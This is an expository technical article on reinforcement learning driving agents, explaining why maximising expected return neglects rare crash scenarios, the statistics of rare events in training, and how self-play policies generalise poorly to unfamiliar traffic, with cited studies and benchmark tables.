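# Predicting when a reinforcement learning driving agent will fail, and the problem of rare and unseen scenarios

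## Driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as failure

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and shifts towards the kinds of action that earned higher ratings. The method is called deep reinforcement learning when a neural network chooses the actions. A driving agent is a program trained this way to choose a vehicle's steering and speed from what it observes. Researchers train these agents almost entirely in simulation, because they crash constantly at first. A trained agent can drive in its simulator for a very long time without an accident and still crash in a situation that its training seldom or never included. Predicting those crashes before the agent reaches a road is harder than measuring how well it drives on average.

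### States, actions, rewards and the expected return

At each moment, the simulated world has a state, which includes the position and speed of every vehicle, the road layout, the traffic lights, and facts no driver can see, such as where the other cars are headed. The agent receives an observation, which is a partial and often noisy account of that state, and picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one drive, from a starting situation until it ends in success, failure or timeout. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training changes it.

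*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained in Gigaflow, a simulator built by a research team at Apple and one of the best-known systems of this kind. The agent observes lanes, road edges, traffic lights, and the sizes, positions, headings and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, but not the other drivers' goals. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. An episode lasts at most 360 seconds, or 1,200 decisions.

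Designers write the reward by hand, and the weights they choose set how much making progress counts relative to avoiding a crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, University of Tartu, 2026) follows the Gigaflow recipe on a map of Tartu. The agent gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. With C at its maximum, a collision at 20 metres per second loses the agent 3 points, as much as it gains from twelve waypoints. Smaller terms cover red lights, lane position and harsh acceleration.

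Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) states the objective of a driving agent in this form. The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and T is the last step. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over everything that varies between episodes: the starting situation, what the other traffic does, noise, and the agent's randomness in choosing actions.

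Discounting can give an agent a reason to run red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set γ to 0.999 per step, so a reward about three and a half minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. Even with this mild discounting, waiting at a red light delays all later rewards, and if the wait is long enough, the agent gets a higher discounted return by running the light. They therefore capped red lights in training at 10 seconds.

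### One pass through the training loop

When an agent has to join a motorway from an on-ramp, designers usually add reward terms for that task. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises collisions, a time-to-collision below 1.2 seconds with the vehicle ahead, and lingering near the end of the acceleration lane. *CARGO* (2026) gives −1 for a collision, penalises late merging, and rewards speed and a suitable gap to the car in front.

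The simulator puts the car on the ramp, fills the motorway with traffic and runs the current policy. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and the computer samples an action from these probabilities, so the car can act differently in the same situation. In one episode it speeds up and merges ahead of a lorry, and in another it brakes, misses the gap and stops at the end of the ramp.

A second network, the critic, then estimates the agent's expected return from each situation it passes through. An action's advantage is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic's estimate. Speeding up turned out better than estimated, so its advantage is positive, while the late braking has a negative advantage.

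The update then adjusts the policy network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar situations and the others less probable. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm in this research, limits how much one update can change the probabilities. The simulator then runs the changed policy, and the cycle repeats.

This loop contains no rule for merging, and agents learn to merge slowly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their agents at intervals on a blocked highway where several lanes had to squeeze into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only the cars on the right got through. At 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes got through, and at 100 billion every car did reliably. Agents get this practice only in situations that the simulator produces.

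### How this differs from copying human drivers

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, and in particular behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. It needs no reward function, but the recordings cover mostly good driving. A cloned driver that drifts half a metre towards the kerb sees a view that is rare in the recordings, responds a little worse than a human would, and drifts further. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this as covariate shift, a gap between training inputs and live inputs, which leads to compounding errors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, argue that collecting more recordings does not by itself solve the problem.

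A reinforcement learning agent practices recovering from its own mistakes during training, but nothing makes it drive like a person unless the reward does. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained purely for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Some groups now combine reinforcement learning with human demonstrations. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), 30 minutes of demonstrations cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% for agents trained on 100 maps. Three hours of demonstrations cut it only to 21.8%.

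### Where driving research and industry use it

Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 relies on self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the other vehicles. Every simulated car then supplies experience, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the learner improves. Self-play also needs little computing hardware. A full Gigaflow run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to motorways shared by cars and articulated lorries, and Rowe and colleagues extended it to agents that work from rendered images. These agents do well in simulators, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that their own work was confined to simulation, and Sisask and colleagues judge the agents' collision and off-road rates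 too high for real roads.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also uses reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner learning loop in which the driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, with a separate AI system grading its behaviour. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the agent's actions change what happens next. If the car swerves, the other cars react, which they would not do in a replay of recorded traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation essential to making reinforcement learning work.

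Reinforcement learning is only one part of such a vehicle. Waymo also trains on recorded driving, once mainly by people and now increasingly by its own cars. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory from the learned model against physical limits and traffic law. Similarly, the lorry-automation company PlusAI has a learned planner that proposes several trajectories and a safety layer that screens them for collisions. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concedes that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own." Both companies are describing their own products, and neither says how much of the driving reinforcement learning accounts for.

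Results on a pure reinforcement learning agent therefore may not hold for a deployed vehicle. The vehicle could fail less often than the agent alone, because a checking layer may stop a trajectory that would have ended in a crash. It could also fail more often, because its sensors miss things, while research agents often receive the exact positions of everything around them.

### What counts as a failure

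A failure is an episode in which the agent violates a stated safety condition, such as "no collision" or "stay on the road". A low return does not necessarily indicate failure, since an agent that drives very slowly on the motorway may receive little reward without ever violating a condition. An agent can also collect reward for five minutes and then hit someone.

The reward can also leave a failure unpenalised. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used for training, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the agent loses points for crossing it. Their agent sometimes avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that they inspected after moving the agent to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Most of the other 84% occurred because the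 two simulators define a violation differently. The training simulator penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises one that has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes.

A definition of failure also has to settle whether to count collisions that the agent didn't cause. Qiu and colleagues penalise only the vehicle at fault, normally the one behind, and penalise both when neither is clearly behind the other. Assigning fault can change the failure rate greatly. In one test, the Gigaflow agent collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenarios, or 0.42%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every case and attributed most of them to the simulated traffic or to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. They held their agent responsible for five avoidable collisions, about 0.01%. The higher figure may be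 more useful to a reader who wants to know whether passengers get hurt, and the lower one to a reader who wants to know whether the policy needs fixing.

### Three questions about failure

People who ask whether an agent will fail may have any of three questions in mind.

The proportion of training runs that yield a safe policy measures how reliable the training method is. Training starts from random weights and draws random scenarios, so two runs of the same code end with different policies, and one may be much worse than the other.

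How often will a given policy fail? Here the training is over and the network is fixed. The answer is its failure probability, the chance that an episode drawn from a stated distribution of scenarios ends in failure:

p = Σ D(s) × f(s)

The sum runs over scenarios s. D(s) is the share of episodes that start from s, and f(s) is the chance that the policy fails there.

Predicting which scenarios a policy will fail in requires f itself, because two policies with the same overall failure rate p can fail in different scenarios. For example, two policies might both fail once in a thousand episodes. The first crashes every time a lorry hides the on-ramp, which happens in one episode in a thousand, while the second crashes occasionally in any kind of scenario. An engineer could retrain the first policy on hidden on-ramps or keep it away from them, but the second has no particular scenario to retrain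 on or avoid.

Most of the testing literature starts with a finished policy and addresses the last two questions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) treats finding failure scenarios and estimating failure probability as separate problems, and warns that the standard test, running the agent on random scenarios and counting failures, can miss them entirely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adds the task of finding the most likely failure.

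### Rare scenarios and unseen ones

The training distribution is the mix of situations the simulator generates. A rare scenario has a small but positive probability in that mix, while an unseen scenario is of a kind the mix does not contain.

Gigaflow offers an example of each. It randomises the temperament of its simulated drivers, and a few of them are willing to drive against the flow of traffic. The agent therefore meets an oncoming car in its own lane only rarely during training, but more training brings more of these encounters. More training would not help it with a police officer who waves cars through a red light, because the simulator never produces one. The agent's observation could not convey the gesture either, since it reduces each road user to a box with a size, a heading and a speed.

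Whether a scenario counts as unseen depends on the agent's training as well as on the event. A burning vehicle on the road ahead, which Waymo gives as an example of an extremely rare scenario, would be unseen for an agent trained in a simulator without fires. No two traffic situations are identical, so what counts as a new kind of scenario is also partly a matter of convention. Sisask and colleagues found that their agent sometimes stopped halfway round tight turns in CARLA, and they suspect that such turns lay outside its training distribution. These turns could be classed as a new kind of scenario or as an extreme case of a familiar one.

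### Safe against what, and where

A claim that a policy is safe is incomplete without a failure condition and a distribution of scenarios. The distribution is often chosen for convenience. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), self-play training draws every traffic scenario with equal likelihood by default, which may not match how often each occurs on the road. In one experiment, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) trains agents in medium-density traffic and tests them at several densities. Each density is a different distribution, so a policy has a separate failure probability for each.

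The Gigaflow agent's best-known figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a test with similar limits. All the other vehicles were copies of the agent, every copy was set to drive cautiously, and the researchers had switched off the random disturbances to vehicle handling used in training.

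## Why maximising average reward neglects rare scenarios

An agent can neglect a rare scenario because its reward makes the risk worth taking, or because training included too few examples to learn from. More simulation can provide more examples, but it won't change a reward that favours accepting an occasional crash.

### Probability times cost

Expected return weights the reward at stake in each scenario by the scenario's probability. Suppose a manoeuvre, such as pulling out close in front of a lorry, gains 1 unit of reward in every episode but causes a crash, with a penalty of 1,000 units, in one episode in 10,000. The expected penalty is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1, so the manoeuvre is worth 0.9 on average. A perfectly trained agent will perform it every time and crash once in 10,000 episodes, and further training will not prevent these crashes.

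The agent's choice changes at a penalty of 10,000, where the expected loss equals the gain. In general, the break-even penalty is g/p, where g is the gain and p is the probability of the crash. A crash 100 times rarer therefore needs a penalty 100 times larger to deter the same manoeuvre.

Published rewards can be far more lenient than that. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. If a collision also prevented the car from reaching its goal, driving would still earn more on average than staying parked unless the car crashed in more than 57% of its drives. But the simulator lets a car continue after a collision, so a car that incurs one collision penalty and still reaches its goal earns a net reward of 0.25.

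In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car left parked. The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored leaving it parked higher than driving. Even under the strictest function, the car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

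An agent trained with a lenient reward may crash less often than the reward would allow. If the agent can avoid a crash without giving up any other reward, any penalty above zero is enough. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress, for example when the agent must choose how much to slow down beside a row of parked vans from which a child might step.

Some designers increase the penalty for a crash by ending the episode. In *CaRL* (2025), the agent earns reward for each stretch of the route it completes. A collision subtracts 1.0 from its reward and ends the drive, so the agent also loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. Sisask and colleagues also end the drive after a collision, but only for agents whose randomly drawn collision weight is at least 0.5. Under either scheme, an agent loses more reward by crashing near the start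 of a route than near the end, although the people in the car would be hurt just as badly.

Averaging causes the same problem in imitation learning. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019) point out that recordings of an expert on a motorway consist mostly of straight driving. A network trained on them can reach a low average error and still do badly on curves and overtakes. They instead trained their network on its worst errors, using conditional value at risk (CVaR).

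### What very large penalties do to training

Raising the penalty to its break-even value or beyond can stop an agent from learning to drive, because agents crash constantly when they start to learn. If an agent crashes in half its drives and the penalty for each crash is 10,000, it loses about 5,000 per drive on average, while a parked car loses nothing. Knox and colleagues note that a learning algorithm could then get stuck at not moving, which is the correct choice while its policy is not safe enough to drive. A parked car gathers no experience, so the agent never improves to the point where driving scores higher than staying parked. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the weight on collisions gradually as the agent improves.

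Milder overcaution can appear well before that point. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains an agent to steer around an obstacle while recovering from a skid. With the designers' chosen weights, the agent succeeded in 81.8% of episodes. A higher safety weight lowered the success rate, apparently because the agent became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre. Each policy drove only 100 test episodes, so the standard error of a success rate is about 4 percentage points and the results are weak evidence for any small drop.

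A larger penalty may also add little safety. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports tests on a simulated robot that has to get past a pillar. The researchers multiplied the contact penalty by 25 and by 50 and trained ten policies at each level. Neither level produced as much clearance as a reward that discourages the robot from coming close to the pillar. They acknowledge that a still larger penalty might have worked, but warn that it could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

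Large penalties also make learning unstable. With the penalty at 10,000, the manoeuvre in front of the lorry returns +1 in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000 and −9,999 in the remaining one. A batch of 1,000 such episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the update makes the manoeuvre more probable. If the batch contains one crash, the average return is −9, and a large update makes the manoeuvre less probable.

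Engineers can reduce these swings by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, but this slows the learning of everything else. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) had to start with a learning rate of about 0.00003 for a telecommunications network planning task where rewards ranged from −10 million to 100,000. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, explain why no single rate may suit such a task. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes every update 1,000 times larger, which requires a different learning rate. If only the rare events carry rewards on that scale, the parts of the policy that handle them need a different rate from the rest. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore used an update rule that sets a separate rate for each policy parameter.

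### Most batches contain no example

Suppose now that the penalty is right. The agent still has to meet the scenario. If a scenario occurs in one episode in a million and the agent learns from batches of 100,000 episodes, the chance that a batch contains no example is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

About nine in ten updates therefore use no information about the scenario. When a batch contains one example, the scenario makes up 1 in 100,000 episodes, which is ten times its true share. Every batch of this size gives the scenario either too little or too much weight, though the errors cancel over many batches.

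The number of episodes needed for a good estimate depends on how much the count of rare events varies. In N episodes, an event of probability p occurs Np times on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The relative error is therefore √(Np) ÷ Np = 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% requires Np = 100, which means 100 million episodes if p is one in a million. With that many episodes, the estimate falls within 10% of the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Reaching that accuracy 95% of the time takes nearly 400 million episodes, and more if some crashes are much more severe than others.

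A similar calculation gives the number of runs needed to test a finished agent, but during training the policy keeps changing, so old examples become outdated. Gigaflow's full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, so an event that occurs once per million kilometres would appear about 1,600 times. Many of those examples would come from policies that training had long since replaced.

Frank and colleagues measured the effect in a small artificial problem with ten ordinary states and a rare event of probability 0.001 per step. The standard learner needs 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of encountering the event. They gave it 2,300 steps for every step of their own method, which simulates the event more often and corrects for the increased frequency. Their method still estimated the long-run reward more accurately. In the telecommunications task, the standard learner reached the same estimates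 in longer runs, so it was estimating the right quantity and lacked only data.

Ciosek and Whiteson's main experiment separates the problem of seeing too few rare episodes from the problem of giving them too little weight in the objective. They used the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should go forwards or backwards, and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. If the car performs about equally well in both settings, the rare episodes account for roughly ten times as much of the expected penalty as all the ordinary ones together, so they carry most of the weight in the objective. Even so, averaged over 48 runs, the standard learner improved in ordinary episodes but made negligible progress on the expected return. The agent learned to handle the rare episodes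 when they kept the same objective but had the simulator produce those episodes more often, correcting for the changed frequency.

### The curse of rarity

Even when a batch contains a dangerous episode, it also contains many ordinary ones, which add noise to the estimated gradient. Training relies on the gradient, which gives, for each network weight, how much a small change in that weight would alter the expected return. The estimate is an average over the episodes in the batch, and each episode's effect on the weights depends partly on chance.

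Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, proved a theorem about this noise. They divide the data into critical events B and normal events A. Let Yᵢ be the gradient from sample i for one network weight, and let μ be the true average that training is trying to find. The usual estimate averages Yᵢ over all n samples. The critical-only estimate also divides by n, but replaces Yᵢ with zero whenever the sample is normal. The theorem compares the two under two conditions:

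- Zero mean: normal samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, or E[Y × I_A] = 0, where I_A is 1 for a normal sample and 0 otherwise.
- Equal size: squared gradients are no larger or smaller in critical samples than elsewhere, or E[Y² × I_B] = E[Y²] × P(B), where I_B is 1 for a critical sample and 0 otherwise.

Given zero mean, both estimates equal μ on average. Their variances per sample then compare as follows:

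Var(critical-only) = P(B) × E[Y²] − μ² ≤ P(B) × (E[Y²] − μ²) = P(B) × Var(usual)

The first step follows from the equal-size condition, and the inequality holds because P(B) is at most 1. The variance of the usual estimate is therefore at least 1/P(B) times that of the critical-only estimate. If critical events make up one sample in a million, the usual estimate needs at least a million times as many samples to reach the same precision.

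Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) repeats the claim. Liu and Feng define rarity as −log₁₀ P(B), roughly the number of zeros in the odds, so this means growth in proportion to 1/P(B), measured relative to the critical-only estimate. If critical gradients stay the same size as the events become rarer, the variance of the usual estimate barely changes, but the average gradient μ shrinks because the critical events that produce it make up a smaller share of the data. An earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022), also mentions a falling signal-to-noise ratio, which describes this effect better.

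This noise can raise the number of episodes needed well beyond the 100 million worked out above. If all critical gradients are alike and both conditions hold, the critical-only estimate gets within 10% of μ after about 100/P(B) episodes, the same 100 million. The usual estimate needs about 100/P(B)², or 100 trillion.

#### How far the two conditions hold

The zero-mean condition is false for most of a driving agent's training. Ordinary episodes teach the agent to hold its lane and make progress, so their average gradient is far from zero at first. It shrinks as the agent masters ordinary traffic but may not reach zero. In the lorry example, ordinary episodes push the agent towards pulling out and critical ones push it away, and training may settle where these pushes cancel. Discarding the ordinary episodes there would bias the gradient estimate and make the car overly cautious. Liu and Feng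 reply that the condition only needs to hold roughly, with the normal contribution far smaller than the critical one. Their example is a testing task in which a network learns to make simulated traffic attack the car under test. That network learns almost nothing from ordinary driving, so the theorem fits this task much better than training a driving agent.

Liu and Feng argue that the equal-size condition holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's weights are random and its gradients are barely related to danger. But that is also when the agent has the most to learn from ordinary episodes, so the two conditions are unlikely to hold together.

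A heavy crash penalty also breaks the equal-size condition, because it enlarges the gradients from crashes. Without that condition, the ratio of the variances is about 1 + 1/(P(B) × k²), where k is how many times larger critical gradients are than normal ones. For one-in-a-million events, the ratio is about a million when k is 1, about 10,000 when k is 10, and only 2 when k is 1,000. The million-fold figure therefore applies when a crash produces a gradient of ordinary size. When the penalty is severe, ordinary episodes add relatively little noise, and the main difficulty is that there are few crashes to learn from.

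The harm depends partly on the learning method. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compares a gradient method, proximal policy optimisation, with an evolutionary method that tries out whole policies and favours those that score best. The two performed similarly when important events were always present, but as the events became rarer, the gradient method performed much worse and the evolutionary one did not. However, the rare events in that study were opportunities to earn a reward by choosing a good partner, and avoiding a rare crash may be harder.

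### Why near misses matter as well as crashes

Liu and Feng warn in their 2022 version that defining the critical events as the crashes may not work, because the gradient depends on rewards as well as penalties. Imagine a lorry that cuts in front of the agent in 1,000 episodes. In 10 of them the agent brakes late and crashes, and in the other 990 it brakes half a second earlier and escapes. A learner trained only on the crashes might make braking less probable, because the agent braked in every one. It needs the escapes to learn that the timing made the difference. Classing the escapes as normal would therefore violate the theorem's zero-mean condition, because they also contribute to the gradient. Much of a crash episode, however, may be uninformative, since nothing dangerous happens until the lorry cuts in.

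Near misses are also far more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. The paper, which is about predicting crashes on real roads, argues mathematically that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that adding high-risk near misses makes the estimates less variable.

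Deciding what counts as a near miss is harder. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Li and colleagues report no consensus on which values signal danger, except when they are very low, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. A threshold set too high fills the critical set with ordinary driving, while one set too low leaves out near misses that the agent could have learned from.

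### The signal fades as the agent improves

As an agent gets safer, it produces fewer failures to learn from. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes produces about 100 failures in a batch of 100,000. If it improves to one failure in a million, it produces about one failure in every ten batches. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate means that ten times as much simulation is needed to produce the same number of failures, which is why Liu and Feng expect learning to get harder as safety improves.

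A dangerous scenario may occur as often as before, but an agent that handles it the same way every time learns little from it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem in methods that sample several drives from one situation and score each against the group. If all the drives earn similar rewards, their advantages are close to zero and the update barely changes the agent. This is especially common in driving, where training often starts from an agent that copies human behaviour, so the sampled drives differ little.

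An agent can also lose a skill it has stopped practising. It uses the same network weights in every scenario, so updates from ordinary episodes may change its response to a danger it no longer meets. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found that, even in toy problems, agents periodically returned to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid.

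*Trial without Error* (2017) reports the same pattern in the video game Pong. After the agent mastered the game, its probability of taking an action that the researchers had marked catastrophic kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Making the agent always choose its most probable action did not lower the rate of catastrophes, but switching off learning did, which suggests that continued training made the agent forget. These were small agents playing simple games. A driving agent trained on very large batches may forget less, but its failure probability could still differ between two versions saved at different points in one training run.

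### The case for maximising the mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. According to the theory, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the average of some measure of value, called utility. Knox and colleagues point out that the return in reinforcement learning serves as utility. If the rewards reflect the true harms and benefits, the policy with the highest expected return is the rational choice under this theory, and it gives a rare crash the right weight. Giving the crash more weight would mean accepting greater harm elsewhere, for example from cars running into the back of an agent that brakes unnecessarily.

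One of the theory's conditions, the continuity axiom, also gives a way to set the penalty. A crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving safely. The axiom states that for some probability p of arriving, a rational person would be indifferent between setting out and staying parked:

U(parked) = p × U(arrive) + (1 − p) × U(crash)

If staying parked has utility 0 and arriving has utility 1, someone who would accept at most one crash in a million drives must assign a crash a utility of −p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of arriving. With p = 0.999999, that is −999,999. Someone who believes that no journey justifies any risk of death rejects the continuity axiom, but could never travel, because every journey carries some risk.

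In practice, designers don't know the correct penalties. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and all eight research teams that described their design process to them had tuned the reward by trial and error. Even a correct penalty for an unseen scenario has no effect on the expected return in training, because the scenario's probability there is zero.

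Of the causes described here, only the low weight given to rare scenarios comes from the objective, and even that is arguably due to the penalties designers chose rather than to averaging. Missing examples, noisy gradients and the fading signal come from learning with finite data, and would remain even with a perfect reward. Raising a penalty to correct the weight can make these data problems worse, because more of the expected return then depends on a few episodes.

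An engineer could test whether a failure comes from too few examples or from the reward by having the simulator produce the rare scenario thousands of times, while scaling down its influence on each update to match its true frequency. If the agent then learns to avoid the crash, the cause was too few examples. If it has learned the scenario thoroughly and still takes the risk, the reward is the cause.

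## How trained agents behave in scenarios they have never met

A trained agent still acts in a scenario it has never met, because its network outputs an action for every input. But during training it received no reward or penalty for its actions in that scenario.

### Why training leaves the behaviour open

The expected return is a weighted sum over scenarios:

J(π) = Σ D(s) × R(π, s)

A policy's expected return in training is the sum of D(s)R(π, s) over all scenarios, where D(s) is the share of training episodes that start from scenario s and R(π, s) is the policy's average return from that scenario. In a rare scenario, D(s) is small but positive, so a larger penalty or more training can change what the agent does. In an unseen scenario, D(s) is zero, so neither a crash nor a perfect drive changes the expected return. If training never includes a burning lorry, two policies can have the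 same expected return even though one would stop for the lorry and the other would drive into it. An engineer therefore can't use expected return to choose between the two training runs.

An agent's behaviour in a scenario it never met in training depends on how its network generalises, which depends on the training data, the network's design and its random initial weights. The agent may still behave well. For example, an agent that has learned to stop behind parked cars will probably stop behind a burning car if it observes both as stationary boxes. But a high return in training is no evidence that it will stop.

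In self-play, an agent drives only among copies of itself, so its training leaves out the very common scenario of meeting a different driver. If all the copies drive on the same side of the road, they earn the same reward whether that side is the left or the right. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

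Sisask and colleagues found a convention of this kind at junctions. They staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The same policy drove both cars. They never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one meeting. The agents had learned to share junctions without using the line, which works as long as both cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

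### How a small error grows

Errors can compound for an agent trained by self-play, as they do for one trained by behavioural cloning. Suppose a human driver doesn't give way where a copy of the agent would have. The agent brakes late, swerves, and ends up angled across the centre line in front of oncoming traffic, a position it may never have encountered in training.

The time an agent spends in unfamiliar states depends mainly on whether it can recover. Let ε be the chance per step that it leaves familiar states, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. If it never returns, it spends about εT²/2 steps in unfamiliar states on average, because once it leaves, it stays in them until the drive ends. If it returns within k steps, the average is at most about εTk. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a drive of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 steps without recovery and at most about 1 step if the agent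 recovers within 10 steps.

Rowe and colleagues measured how much practice at recovery helps camera-based agents. They first trained a teacher by self-play, giving it the exact positions of other vehicles. A student then drove every car in the simulator from rendered images, while the teacher showed what it would have done from each state the student reached. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, this student scored 33.2, compared with 18.6 for a student with the same network trained by behaviour cloning.

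A second test compared a larger self-play student with the same network trained on human driving. The self-play student scored lower from ordinary starting positions (77.8 against 80.9) but higher from positions shifted off the normal path (63.5 against 59.4). Rowe and colleagues also show one example in which both start close to the edge of the road. The self-play student slows and steers back into its lane, while the cloned one drifts off the road. The scores from shifted positions are better evidence than this single example.

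The self-play student lost its advantage on HUGSIM's hardest tier, where other vehicles try to cause collisions. It scored 21.6, while the cloned student scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play student often gave way to the attackers and got stuck, whereas the cloned student drove fast enough to outrun them. Across the whole test, the cloned student's collisions were also faster, averaging 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play student.

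### The same policy in different traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) introduced BehaviorBench, a test that keeps the policy and the starting scenes fixed and changes who drives the other cars. They took 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded American traffic. They chose those with the most interaction, judged for example by how many recorded paths crossed that of the car under test and how long its time-to-collision stayed below three seconds. Each scene earns

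score = N × R × G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, R is 1 if it stays on the road, and G is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0, so a single failure reduces the scene's score to zero. The terms in brackets lie between 0 and 1, and the published figure is the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100. A policy that scores 45 succeeds in at least 45% of scenes, and in more if it loses points for uncomfortable or badly centred driving in the scenes where it succeeds.

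The researchers trained the self-play policy for 100 billion steps with a simple fixed reward covering goals, collisions and leaving the road. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the results. For comparison, they tested PDM, a rule-based planner that evaluates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded human driving. The rule-based traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for bringing a car up to a target speed while keeping a gap to the car ahead. The hybrid planner combines PDM with the self-play policy.

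| Who drives the other cars | Self-play policy | PDM | SMART | Hybrid planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 74.0 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 62.9 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 57.1 |
| A self-play policy set to be cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 20.7 | 38.3 | 52.4 |

The self-play policy did best in the traffic it had trained with. The standard deviation of its scores across seeds was only 1.4 to 3.1 points in these five kinds of traffic, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Distelzweig and colleagues also tracked how often the policy caused collisions during training. The rate stayed close to zero in self-play traffic, but in IDM traffic it was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort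 and lane position, widened the gap further.

### What else could explain the gaps

Self-play traffic may be easier than IDM traffic for every planner, which would explain some of the difference in scores. PDM and SMART never trained in self-play traffic, yet each scored 5 to 6 points higher in it than in IDM traffic. The self-play policy scored 14 points higher, which leaves about 9 points that familiarity with the traffic could explain. Familiarity could explain less of the gain when it is measured in proportion to each score, since PDM and SMART gained about 20% and the self-play policy 32%. The collision rates are clearer evidence of overfitting, because the total score also falls when a car fails to reach its goal.

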